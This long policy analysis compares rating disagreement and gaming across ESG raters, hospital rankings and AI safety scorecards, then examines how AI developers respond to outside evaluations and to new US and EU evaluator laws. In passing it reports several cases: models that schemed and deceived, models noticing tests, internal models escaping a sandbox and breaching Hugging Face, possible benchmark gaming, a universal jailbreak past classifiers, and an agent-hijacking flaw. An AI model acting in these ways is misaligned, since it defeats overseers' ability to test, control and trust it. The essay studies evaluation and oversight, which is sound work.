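Regression to the mean may explain part of this. The study measured companies' practices with MSCI's own scores, and an unusually low score makes a downgrade more likely. If the score was low partly by mistake, it will tend to rise again whatever the company does, just as an unusually high score will tend to fall. Environmental and social scores did not show the same rebound, so this is unlikely to be the full explanation. A more serious limitation is that a higher MSCI governance score doesn't prove that a company is better governed.

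The ratings gave managers some reason to respond. Two years after a downgrade, American funds with an ESG objective owned 13% less of a company than just before the downgrade. But these funds own so little that, at the average level of ownership in the sample, the fall amounts to about $800,000 of shares in a company worth $10 billion. Share prices fell by up to 3.8% relative to their expected level, or about $380 million for the same company. The funds' own selling can't easily explain such a large drop, so other investors probably reacted to the downgrade or to whatever had caused it.

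Only MSCI's rating was closely related to what ESG funds held. Once the researchers accounted for it, ratings from four other agencies did not help explain those holdings further. American companies therefore had, in effect, one evaluator for ESG fund investment, so disagreement among raters is a poor explanation for the companies' lack of environmental response.

*Do investors respond to mechanical changes in ESG ratings* reports that ESG funds became more likely to pick a company after its rating rose for mechanical reasons unrelated to its conduct. A company can therefore benefit from a higher rating without doing anything to deserve it.

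Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2024), in *ESG Ratings Management*, found signs that companies respond to changes in how ratings are weighted. They studied monthly scores from Sustainalytics, which sometimes changes the weights of its criteria. When the weight of a criterion rose by one percentage point, companies' raw scores on it rose in the same month by about 14% of a typical change. Few companies could improve their conduct that quickly. Sustainalytics sends companies a draft for comment before it publishes a rating, so they can supply a new document or argue for a better score. The effect was strongest for criteria that measure preparedness, many of which involve having a written policy.

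The extra points did not predict fewer damaging news reports over the following year, and there was little sign of change in companies' releases of toxic chemicals over the following two years. This doesn't prove that companies didn't improve, especially if the extra points were small. Sustainalytics might also have changed how it scored a criterion when it changed the criterion's weight, and scores did become more volatile in those months. But scores also rose on average, which a change of method alone gives no reason to expect. This is the best evidence of gaming here, and it comes from a market with many competing raters.

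Clementino and Perkins interviewed companies in Italy for *How do companies respond to environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings?* They found that some companies conformed and others resisted, depending partly on whether managers thought a good score would bring any benefit.

### Whether disagreement itself changes conduct

The studies above track how companies react to individual ratings. Newer studies test whether companies behave differently when their raters disagree more, and most of them use data on Chinese companies listed on the mainland exchanges.

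Li (2026) found in *Does ESG rating disagreement undermine ESG performance under mandatory disclosure?* that greater disagreement went with worse ESG performance later, mainly in governance, and pointed to difficulty raising money as one reason. Wang, Xiao and colleagues found in *Does ESG rating disagreement discourage corporate green innovation?* that companies produced less green innovation where raters disagreed more. *ESG Rating Disagreement, Information Disclosure Quality, and ESG Fund Holdings* (2026) reports that ESG funds were less likely to own companies whose raters disagreed, and owned less of them, which would reduce the reward for a good rating.

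Other researchers reach the opposite conclusion about innovation. *ESG Rating Disagreement and Corporate Total Factor Productivity* (2024) cites several studies suggesting that companies respond to disagreement by pursuing more green innovation, though it warns that some stakeholders may see this as greenwashing, a show of environmental concern with little substance. If the effect is strong and well measured, studies of much the same population of companies should at least agree on its direction.

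Christensen and colleagues find that companies whose raters disagree also disclose more and tend to have very low or very high average ratings. Either trait could affect what a company does next. Comparing each company with itself over time controls for its permanent traits, but not for a new chief executive or a scandal that affects both its ratings and its conduct. Li also uses instrumental variables, a method that requires a factor that changes disagreement and affects conduct only through that disagreement. Such a factor is hard to find because most events that divide raters also give managers something to respond to. A more convincing test would use changes that raters or index companies make for their own reasons, such as redrawing industry boundaries.

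In theory, disagreement among raters could weaken companies' incentives to improve, because no improvement is reliably rewarded. *Aggregate Confusion* makes this argument but does not test it. Disagreement could also protect against gaming, because a company that tunes itself to one rater's formula gains little from the others.

How much harm disagreement does probably depends on what the raters disagree about. In *The Market for ESG Ratings*, Azarmsa and Shapiro model raters who can specialise or generalise. If one rater studies only pollution and the other only labour practices, their ratings disagree as much as possible, but an investor who buys both learns the most. If both raters divide their time between the two topics, their ratings agree more and the investor learns less. They conclude that the amount of disagreement is a poor guide to how much harm it does. In an earlier version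 of the model, inaccurate ratings may lead companies to put in too little effort.

In the real market, more of the disagreement comes from measurement than from scope. This somewhat favours the first reading, because an error about who chairs the board doesn't encourage a company to do anything. But it isn't conclusive, because two imperfect measures of labour practices, such as staff turnover and lawsuits, could still be harder to game together than either alone.

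Disagreement may also discourage companies from improving their environmental practices more than it discourages them from writing policies. The raters' scores for environmental policy had an average correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.36 for water and 0.38 for energy. A company that writes a policy can therefore be more confident that several raters will notice than a company that uses less water can be. The tuning that Cornaggia and Cornaggia found was also strongest where a document might be enough to raise a score. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it would explain why scores rose quickly while environmental performance improved little.

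### Hospital ratings

American hospitals also face several public raters they did not choose. In 2015 Matthew Austin and colleagues compared four national rating systems, those of U.S. News & World Report, Healthgrades, the Leapfrog Group and Consumer Reports. Of the 844 hospitals that at least one system rated as a high performer, only 10% received that rating from another system, and none received it from all four. The systems measured different things. For example, U.S. News focused on difficult specialist care, while Leapfrog looked at safety problems such as infections and errors.

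The 10% figure somewhat overstates how much the two raters disagree. Leapfrog gave its top grade to hundreds of hospitals while Healthgrades chose only 100, so most of the hospitals with Leapfrog's top grade could not have made the Healthgrades list even if the two had agreed completely about quality.

No study seems to have measured how this disagreement affects hospitals, but there is good research on how they respond to single reports. Judith Hibbard and colleagues studied a public report on 24 hospitals in Wisconsin. Those hospitals did more to improve quality than hospitals that received a private report or none, and their results later improved in the clinical area the report covered. Their market share hardly changed, so they were probably motivated more by concern for their reputation than by loss of patients. The 24 hospitals were not chosen at random, and an employers' group in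 their area had organised the report, so they may have faced other pressure to improve.

New York and Pennsylvania published death rates after heart bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. David Dranove and colleagues (2003) found that hospitals and surgeons responded partly by avoiding sicker patients, who ended up with worse results. They followed everyone on Medicare who had a heart attack, including people who never had the operation. Surgical death rates alone could have made the policy look like a success.

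Medicare's website, Hospital Compare, seems to have had little effect, good or bad. Andrew Ryan and colleagues (2012) found a modest fall in deaths from heart failure beyond existing trends, but none in deaths from heart attack or pneumonia. However, earlier Medicare reports had already covered many of the same hospitals, so the website may have had little effect because it added little new information.

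### Scorecards for AI developers

Public scorecards of AI developers resemble ESG ratings. The raters publish grades without the developer's consent and work largely from published policies, and no later event shows which rater was right, as a bond default can for credit ratings. If scorecards follow the same pattern as ESG ratings, requiring developers to publish more could make raters disagree more, at least until they settle on how to judge what they read. Developers would also find it easiest to raise their grades on criteria that a new document can satisfy.

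AI safety grades differ from ESG ratings chiefly in how much money depends on them. Some ESG funds can hold only companies with a certain grade, and an MSCI downgrade precedes a measurable fall in the share price. AI safety grades have no obvious counterpart to those funds. Developers therefore have less reason to game a scorecard than companies have to game MSCI, and less financial reason to make real improvements. The Wisconsin hospital report suggests that concern for reputation can be enough to prompt improvement, but it covered specific clinical results that staff could work on. A letter grade for a company's whole approach to safety gives its engineers less information about what to improve.

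There are also only a handful of frontier developers to study. Cornaggia and Cornaggia could look for gaming because Sustainalytics rated many companies every month on dozens of criteria, and because they could compare the scores with news reports and emissions records. With so few companies, researchers doing a similar study of scorecards would struggle to tell a real response from coincidence.

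## How AI developers have responded to outside evaluations

For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler looked for public evidence that AI developers act on outsiders' findings. They collected 449 reports published by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, which contained 1,120 separate findings about frontier models. They classed 211 of these findings as adverse results that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might be a safety hazard by the developers' own published standards. Of the 179 that met their criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had received no specific and proportionate public response.

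### What counts as a response

A response counted only if the company itself had published a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and had credited the outside finding. A developer would therefore count as not having responded if it fixed a flaw without announcing it, described the fix in a system card without naming the evaluator, or removed the weakness from its next model without mentioning the report.

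Unannounced fixes may well be common, because developers often see evaluators' findings before publication. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) assumes that evaluators will share their full private findings with the developer's staff before publishing anything, as METR has done in pilot projects. A developer that fixes a flaw at that stage has little to gain from disclosing it.

The 25 documented responses, 14% of the total, are a rough minimum because developers may have fixed other problems without saying so. If they had silently fixed half of the other 154 problems, the true response rate would be 57%. Even the minimum is uncertain, because a company can credit an evaluator for a change it was already planning, and announcing a mitigation doesn't prove that it works.

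Outsiders still can't check a fix that nobody has announced, and rival developers can't copy it. Governments also gave developers little reason to respond. The Belfer Center team found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings in some documented way, and only one case involved binding action. In Gujarat, truthful audits reduced pollution where a regulator could act on them.

The study's headline figures don't show whether developers respond more often when several evaluators report the same problem, because they pool findings that one evaluator made with findings that others confirmed. A difference between the two groups would be hard to interpret even if the figures were separated. A problem that three teams find independently is likely to be more serious and easier to reproduce, so the developer might have fixed it after one report.

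### Three scorecards of the same companies

Scorecards offer another way to look for responses, because they grade the same companies repeatedly. Three groups published grades in December 2025, each measuring something different:

- Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 kinds of information they might disclose, from training data to whistleblower policies.
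- Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) graded companies in six areas of safety.
- Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded 12 companies' safety frameworks, the policies in which developers say how they will manage catastrophic risks. The team, from SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ran from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, with a median of 18%.

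Five frontier developers appear in all three, and their relative ranks are similar:

| Company | Transparency | AI Safety Index | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Meta | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| xAI | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Kendall's W for these rankings is 0.82, while three random rankings would average 0.33. Scorecards of companies therefore seem to agree more than safety tests of models do, though five companies is a very small sample. The scorecards are also not independent, because the Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for one of its six areas, and all three scorecards rely heavily on what companies publish. A developer could probably improve its grades on all three by publishing more.

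The disagreement over Meta and Google DeepMind comes mostly from what each evaluation covers. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead because its framework describes specific threats and how the company will monitor models after release, while Google DeepMind's relies on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also counts research and actual testing, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Google DeepMind could overtake Meta in Stelling and colleagues' evaluation by rewriting a few sentences, but Meta would need years of research to catch up on AI Lab Watch.

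### How the grades changed

The Transparency Index has the longest record of these scorecards. Its average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025. The rise in 2024 is the clearest sign that developers responded to any of the scorecards. That year the researchers asked companies to submit reports, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. The gains were uneven, ranging from 50 points for AI21 Labs to one point for OpenAI.

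Much of this new information described what companies were already doing. Several, for instance, clarified that they did not use human labour to create training data. Wan and colleagues report that some companies also developed internal processes for preparing these disclosures, a modest change in practice. Companies did not always keep disclosing the same information. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

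The drop in scores in 2025 is harder to interpret, because 55 of the 100 indicators were new and only nine were unchanged. Some indicators became stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point for any clear description of its model's capabilities, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for. The number of companies submitting reports also fell from 14 to seven. The new indicators don't as easily explain why Meta lost 29 points while Amazon lost two.

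The five Frontier Model Forum members in the 2025 index all scored near the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers do only enough to avoid a bad rank because they have no incentive to earn an excellent one. But DeepSeek and Alibaba also scored near the middle, and they don't belong to the Forum. The five members are also similar businesses with similar legal concerns, so they might disclose about the same amount even if nobody ranked them.

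The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* shows different results for documents and outcomes. The table compares two areas in the July 2025 edition with the same areas a year later, in the 2026 edition.

| Company | Safety frameworks, 2025 | Safety frameworks, 2026 | Current harms, 2025 | Current harms, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | B- | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | B | C |
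| Google DeepMind | D+ | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ | D- |
| xAI | D+ | D | D+ | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F | D- | D | C- |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D | D- |

Five of the seven companies scored higher on frameworks, and five scored lower on current harms, a category that covers safety benchmarks, safeguards and incidents. ESG raters similarly saw companies' scores rise without a matching change in conduct. But the 2026 edition added indicators for major safety incidents and military use to current harms, so part of the decline may come from a harder test. Experts also choose their own weights within each area, and the panel changed slightly between editions.

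Small changes in overall grades are even less informative. OpenAI fell from a C+ in December 2025 to a C in July 2026, but its July score of 2.28 was just below the 2.3 needed for a C+.

### Changes to documents and to practice

At least one developer changed a policy after receiving a grade. In July 2025, OpenAI was the only company in the AI Safety Index that had published its full whistleblowing policy, and the index recommended that Anthropic do the same. Anthropic had done so by the 2026 edition. California's SB 53, a law that requires large developers to give staff an anonymous way to report dangers, took effect between the two editions, so the grade may have made little difference. Publishing a policy also doesn't show that people can safely use it. The index's reviewers found that the whistleblowing track records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies.

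Regulation may also explain most of the improvement in frameworks. The Future of Life Institute notes that five developers published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, but these documents often promised less than before. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Anthropic's framework grade rose during the year it did this, which suggests that evaluators can give more credit for detail than for promises that would constrain a developer.

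Stelling and colleagues compared successive versions of two developers' frameworks. Google DeepMind had defined one danger level as AI that speeds up AI research to, for example, twice its 2020–2024 pace. In the next version, it wrote only "substantially accelerating from historical rates". In February 2025 xAI published a draft with specific capability thresholds and a commitment to let outside teams test its safeguards. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests. xAI published the final framework in August without the capability thresholds or the commitment to outside testing.

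Both companies controlled the standard that outsiders were grading them against, so they could make these changes without improving a model or gaming a test. SaferAI lowered their scores for vaguer wording, but evidently not by enough to deter them. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold, and its internal practice could be stricter than its public text. Neither xAI nor Google DeepMind explained its changes, whereas Anthropic published a long argument for dropping its pause pledge.

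SaferAI also helped write one of the 12 frameworks it graded, which belongs to G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates. G42 came third with 24%, ahead of Meta and Google DeepMind. SaferAI discloses its role, and G42 may simply have taken good advice. But a rater that helps draft a document knows which sentences will earn points.

Companies can also stop cooperating. In 2026, xAI for the first time did not answer the AI Safety Index's questionnaire, and it fell from fourth to seventh place. But companies that don't cooperate can still outscore those that do. In 2025, Anthropic did not submit a report to the Transparency Index and still scored higher than Google, Meta and OpenAI, which did.

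### Findings that led to fixes

System cards and company blogs describe several cases in which developers changed a model or a safeguard because of an outside finding. In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of their work with the American and British government institutes. The American institute had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a browser and other software for its user. An attacker who combined these flaws with a hijacking attack could take control of the session about half the time and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI had already released the product, and it fixed the flaws within one business day of the report.

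The UK's AISI instead tested the same product's safeguards against biological misuse. It sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and OpenAI responded with engineering fixes, stricter enforcement of its rules, and new training for the classifiers that screen conversations for dangerous content. This resembles the worked example in which a second evaluator helped by covering a property the first had missed. The two institutes' findings didn't conflict, so OpenAI could act on both.

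The institutes found a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past safeguards that works for many different requests. It disguised harmful exchanges so that Anthropic's classifiers missed them. Anthropic says it redesigned the safeguards against the whole class of attack instead of blocking that one method. If so, attacks of the same class that Anthropic had never seen should also succeed less often, and a different team of attackers could test that.

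In 2025, before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, Apollo Research tested an early version and advised against releasing it, even internally, because it schemed and deceived so readily. Anthropic traced much of the problem to the model's willingness to follow harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. Anthropic had also noticed this willingness in its own tests, and reduced it with further training. In the system card, Anthropic said it was confident that the final model was no worse in Apollo's scenarios than an earlier Claude model, but it based this on its own tests rather than a repeat by Apollo. The model probably improved, but it is unclear how much Apollo contributed.

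When OpenAI released its open models, gpt-oss, in August 2025, it gave an unusually exact count of the outside recommendations it had acted on. It had tried to train the models to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a malicious user could achieve, and asked METR, SecureBio and an academic researcher to review its method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. These included 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent but only 2 of the other 10, so the reviewers' priorities seem to have mattered. The overall rate is far higher than the Belfer Center found, but OpenAI had invited these reviewers, and they were suggesting improvements to a test, which take less work than changes to a model.

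### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. The exercise offers a rare view of how developers react when metrics conflict. It was not an independent evaluation, because the two companies are competitors and each had designed its tests with its own models in mind.

On OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of the questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered far more of them but made many more errors. Anthropic's models would therefore do better on a metric that counts only false statements, and OpenAI's would do better on one that counts correct answers. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, told TechCrunch that the right balance was probably in between, with OpenAI's models refusing more often and Anthropic's attempting more answers.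 The disagreement between the metrics showed that the companies had balanced refusals against errors differently, which would have been harder for either to see from a single score.

Anthropic found in its tests that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated too readily with harmful requests, and that every model tested except o3 sometimes told users what they wanted to hear. OpenAI replied that GPT-5, which it had just released, did better on both. The tests are very unlikely to have caused that improvement, because they took place only weeks before the release.

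### Which results developers publish

Developers also decide how much a system card says about each test. The Future of Life Institute (2025) counted about two pages on external evaluations in the 122-page system card for Claude 4. Page counts are a crude measure, since even a finding as important as Apollo's advice against release fits in a paragraph.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared what the reports for OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro disclosed about tests for chemical and biological misuse. Each report included useful details that the others left out. All three were weak on examples of test material and on the exact conditions under which the developer tried to draw out the model's abilities. Although these were among the most detailed reports of their time, the gaps make it hard to tell whether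 two developers' results really differ.

Developers sometimes stop tracking a whole category of risk. OpenAI used to report how persuasive its models were, and rated GPT-4.5 a medium risk for persuasion in February 2025. In April it removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks and said it would address persuasion through usage rules and investigations of misuse. Google DeepMind has since added manipulation to its own framework. Because only one of the two companies now tracks this kind of risk, outsiders can't use the companies' reports to compare their models on it.

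Replacing a metric can also be an improvement. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI said its standard refusal test had become too easy and introduced a harder one with conversations closer to real use. It published the results of both, which lets readers separate a change in the model from a change in the test. Keeping an easy metric can mislead readers more than dropping it. For example, a bias score such as BBQ-accuracy can rise because the model reasons better, even if it is no less biased.

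Developers can also change how they measure a metric without changing its name. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test with 500 tasks, OpenAI reported results for 477 tasks, while Anthropic switched to using all 500. Anthropic averaged its scores over five attempts for one model and 25 for another. These changes may have innocent explanations, such as tight release schedules or broken tests. To find evidence of selective reporting, researchers would need to check whether developers drop or alter metrics more often after bad results than after good ones, but only the developers have the unpublished results.

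Many developers publish no safety results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of 857 models from nine Chinese companies. Only nine models had a published result by launch day. The companies may have tested more models privately, and the count goes back to 2021, when few developers anywhere published such tests.

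### Minimum compliance, gaming and robust improvement

The table gives the most plausible reading of each case and the main alternative.

| Case | Most plausible reading | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Fuller safety frameworks in 2025–26 | Minimum compliance, mostly with new laws | Developers learned how to manage risk better |
| Forum members in the middle on transparency | Minimum compliance | Similar businesses disclose similar amounts |
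| xAI's missing thresholds | Lowering its own standard | The draft thresholds were badly chosen |
| ChatGPT Agent's security fixes | Real but narrow improvement | OpenAI would soon have found the flaws itself |
| Anthropic's redesigned classifiers | Robust improvement, if the redesign works | Anthropic was already planning it |
| Further training of Claude Opus 4 | Real improvement of unknown breadth | Anthropic's own tests prompted it |

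No row shows clear gaming of a safety test, but this is weak reassurance because gaming is the response developers are least likely to announce, and detecting it takes a fresh test or access to the training data. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether companies have simply trained their models to game the alignment benchmarks they report. The training against scheming that OpenAI developed with Apollo Research raises a similar doubt, since the models may have behaved better partly because they recognised the tests.

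Other pressures often explain a safety change better than an evaluation does. OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT within days of a lawsuit in August 2025 over a teenager's suicide. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training in 2026 after their models misbehaved. Developers also need to satisfy customers, few of whom would let an agent use their accounts if strangers could take it over. Both companies employ many people who want to make AI safer regardless of who is evaluating them.

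These explanations are easier to tell apart when a developer responds quickly to a specific report. A fix made within a day of the report almost certainly came from it. But when a framework grows longer over a year in which two laws take effect and three groups publish grades, almost any of these explanations could be right.

In nearly all the documented fixes, the developer repaired a problem that one evaluator had found, and other evaluators either agreed or tested different things. The public record contains very few cases in which a developer had to choose between conflicting verdicts, so it offers little evidence of how developers make that choice.

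### Do evaluations mainly legitimize developers?

Some people who worry about catastrophic risks from AI think outside evaluations do more for developers' reputations than for safety. They argue that testing achieves little unless a bad result can stop a release, and that it leaves outsiders to prove a model is dangerous when developers should have to prove it is safe. They also doubt that evaluators are independent, because developers control access to the models and the two groups hire from each other.

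Developers say that one purpose of outside testing is to build trust. OpenAI writes that it invites external experts partly to "foster trust in the depth of our capability evaluations and safeguards". *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are expanding this work amid questions about evaluators' independence and the state of the science. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) asks whether Anthropic's version will create meaningful oversight. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, has said that she wouldn't describe METR's past work as meaningful oversight, partly because confidentiality agreements gave it no formal authority to raise an alarm.

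Evaluators reply that they never promised to certify systems as safe. The AI Security Institute says in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* that the science is too young to provide confident assurance that a system is safe. It sees its tests as a way to encourage developers' best efforts and give them feedback, for example on particular attacks that get past a safeguard. Defenders of evaluation add that lawmakers can more easily require testing when experienced testers already exist, and that Europe, California and New York have now passed laws on frontier AI.

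The critics are right that evaluations rarely have binding consequences, since only one of the 211 findings led to any. But the fixes to ChatGPT Agent and to Anthropic's classifiers are hard to dismiss as public relations, because the institutes had found flaws that real attackers could have used to cause harm. An evaluation can improve a safeguard and also make the developer look more trustworthy than it is, especially if readers remember that an outside body tested the model but forget what it found.

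Having several evaluators could make this worse, because a developer can list them all in a system card as if the number alone were reassuring. An evaluator can limit the effect by refusing to give a verdict it can't support. Apollo Research did this in early 2026 with Claude Opus 4.6. The model's output referred to being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little from the results about how the model really behaved, so Apollo gave Anthropic no formal assessment to publish.

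## Rules on who chooses, pays and publishes

Before 2008, bond issuers chose their raters, paid them and could keep a bad rating private. America's first laws on AI evaluation take some of these freedoms away from AI developers and leave others in place. The laws' main duties have not yet taken effect, so predictions about how they will change safety work are inferred from the economic models and the record of other industries.

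### California and Illinois

California's SB 813 lets a state agency designate private evaluators as independent verification organizations (IVOs). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2026, and the agency has until 2028 to say how evaluators can apply. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in July, requires large frontier developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. It applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than a set amount of computing power.

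GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the signed California text. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is a version of SB 315 from before it became law, but its audit terms match those in Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a law firm's summary of the final Act. The two laws treat evaluators quite differently:

| | California SB 813 | Illinois SB 315 |
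|---|---|---|
| Who picks the evaluator? | The developer, if it wants one | The developer |
| Who pays? | The developer may, at market rates and regardless of the result | The developer, regardless of the result |
| Whose metric? | The IVO's own, which it describes when it applies | The law's requirements and the developer's own safety framework |
| Must results be public? | No | A summary and a redacted report, within 30 days |
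| What follows from failure? | No penalty | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |

SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire an IVO, or to publish the results if they do. IVOs must report every year on their methods and any changes in their funding, but they don't have to publish their findings about individual companies. A developer could therefore commission several assessments and publish only the most favorable. Developers can't tie an IVO's fee to the result, but an IVO that gives an unfavorable assessment may still lose the next year's contract.

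An assessment mainly gives a developer some legal protection. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. That clause concerns whether an audit took place and doesn't mention its result. A developer's lawyers might want an audit on file but worry that a critical one would help the plaintiff. This gives the developer a reason to pick an undemanding IVO and do the minimum to satisfy it.

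An earlier version of the bill, from 2025, would have given certified developers an affirmative defence, which can defeat a claim even if the plaintiff's facts are true, according to the law firm Pillsbury. That would have made a lenient certifier far more valuable to developers. In another version, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a state commission would have set minimum standards for legal compliance and advanced standards for safety. Under the final law, each IVO proposes its own metrics, though the agency must develop criteria for judging IVOs and consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. Dropping the defence reduced the reward for shopping for a lenient IVO, but it also gave developers less reason to hire one.

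Starting in 2029, a companion law, AB 1405, will bar anyone not registered with the state from selling certain AI audits, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors must avoid conflicts of interest, and members of the public can report misconduct. The final version bars auditors from taking a job with a client only during the audit, whereas an earlier version would have barred them for 12 months afterward.

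Illinois gives developers much less freedom to hide a result, but a lot of freedom to set the standard they are audited against. Each developer writes a framework describing how it will manage catastrophic risks, including how it decides that a model has become dangerous. The auditor then assesses the developer's internal controls and checks whether it has met the law's requirements, which include following its own framework. The audit clause doesn't require the auditor to rerun a safety test or judge whether the developer's thresholds are adequate.

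This should make developers better at keeping their promises. It may also lead them to promise less, because breaking their own framework is a violation. Google DeepMind and xAI made specific thresholds vaguer or dropped them before the law existed. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish a justification within 30 days, which might discourage the more embarrassing rollbacks. The fines probably won't deter much, because even for the smallest company the law covers, the maximum for a first violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

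The developer must publish a redacted audit report even if it is unfavourable, but this duty begins only when it receives the report. Before hiring an auditor, it could informally ask several how they would interpret a vague commitment and choose the most accommodating, as banks may have done with rating agencies after the financial crisis. Redactions could also hide important findings, although the law allows them only for reasons such as security and trade secrets, and the developer must describe and justify them.

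Developers had some say in these terms. The website of radio station Rewind 93.5 reports that lawmakers clarified auditors' qualifications and the content of the audit after Anthropic and others raised concerns. The others included the state's emergency management agency, so the changes weren't necessarily concessions to industry.

### Connecticut, Congress and the EU

Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May 2026, is more centralised than California's approach. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that it creates a pilot in which the state can select up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against the state's risk standards. A shared standard leaves developers less room to shop for a lenient IVO, since the IVOs should differ mainly in how strictly they apply it. But American garages also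 apply a single emissions standard, and drivers still look for lenient garages. Much will depend on whether developers can choose which IVO assesses them.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require outside assessments nationwide. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists sponsors from both parties and shows that the House sent the bill to committee in July. In that version, very large developers would have to undergo repeated assessments by licensed IVOs, according to BillTrack50. Kalkar and colleagues give the interval as six months. The Commerce Department would license the IVOs under conflict-of-interest rules, and the Government Accountability Office, a watchdog that works for Congress, would monitor whether the IVO market had enough capacity.

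The Commerce Secretary could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. PolicyRisk puts the civil penalty for defying such an order at up to $10 million, with possible criminal charges. Losing the right to sell a model would hurt a developer far more than Illinois's fines. However, the risk must be imminent, so a failed assessment might not be enough to justify a suspension.

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, explains that the July version would take precedence over new state laws on auditing. The federal evaluator's verdict might then be the only one that counted. If states could add their own requirements, a developer might have to satisfy both a federal evaluator and a state auditor, which would make a lenient federal evaluator less useful to the developer.

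Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", as quoted in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. The Code makes exceptions for models similar to one already shown to be safe, and for developers that search for a qualified evaluator but can't find one.

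The developer appoints the evaluator and then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It reports its reasoning to the EU's AI Office, while the public may see only a summary. An unfavourable evaluation doesn't automatically stop a release. Developers therefore have more reason to find a qualified evaluator than a demanding one.

### Evaluators inside the company

Voluntary agreements may affect developers sooner than most of these laws. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman then did the same. This kind of evaluation is harder to prepare for than a benchmark because an evaluator who works inside a company can examine how it monitors its own AI agents, read internal documents and question staff.

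METR has taken part in two short trials. In March, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In the summer, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how internal models had escaped a restricted test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

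The developer decides which evaluators get access, and no law stops it from ending that access. Payment is less of a problem for METR, which says it takes no money from frontier developers, according to Curi (2026) in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*. But one of the lead investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to someone who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation after the investigation, and an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. Some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluators are too close to the companies. AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at a developer are well suited to testing its models.

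Kalkar and colleagues report that tensions over publishing findings already threaten the independence of embedded evaluations. METR's Frontier Risk Report has stronger terms than most, since METR can publish it without the developers' approval. But an exit clause can undo much of such a right if it lets a developer withdraw and keep adverse findings private. Suppose five developers take part, the evaluator finds serious problems at two, and those two leave. The published report would then cover only the other three, which had good results. Announcing the participants at the start would help, because readers could see who had left and ask why.

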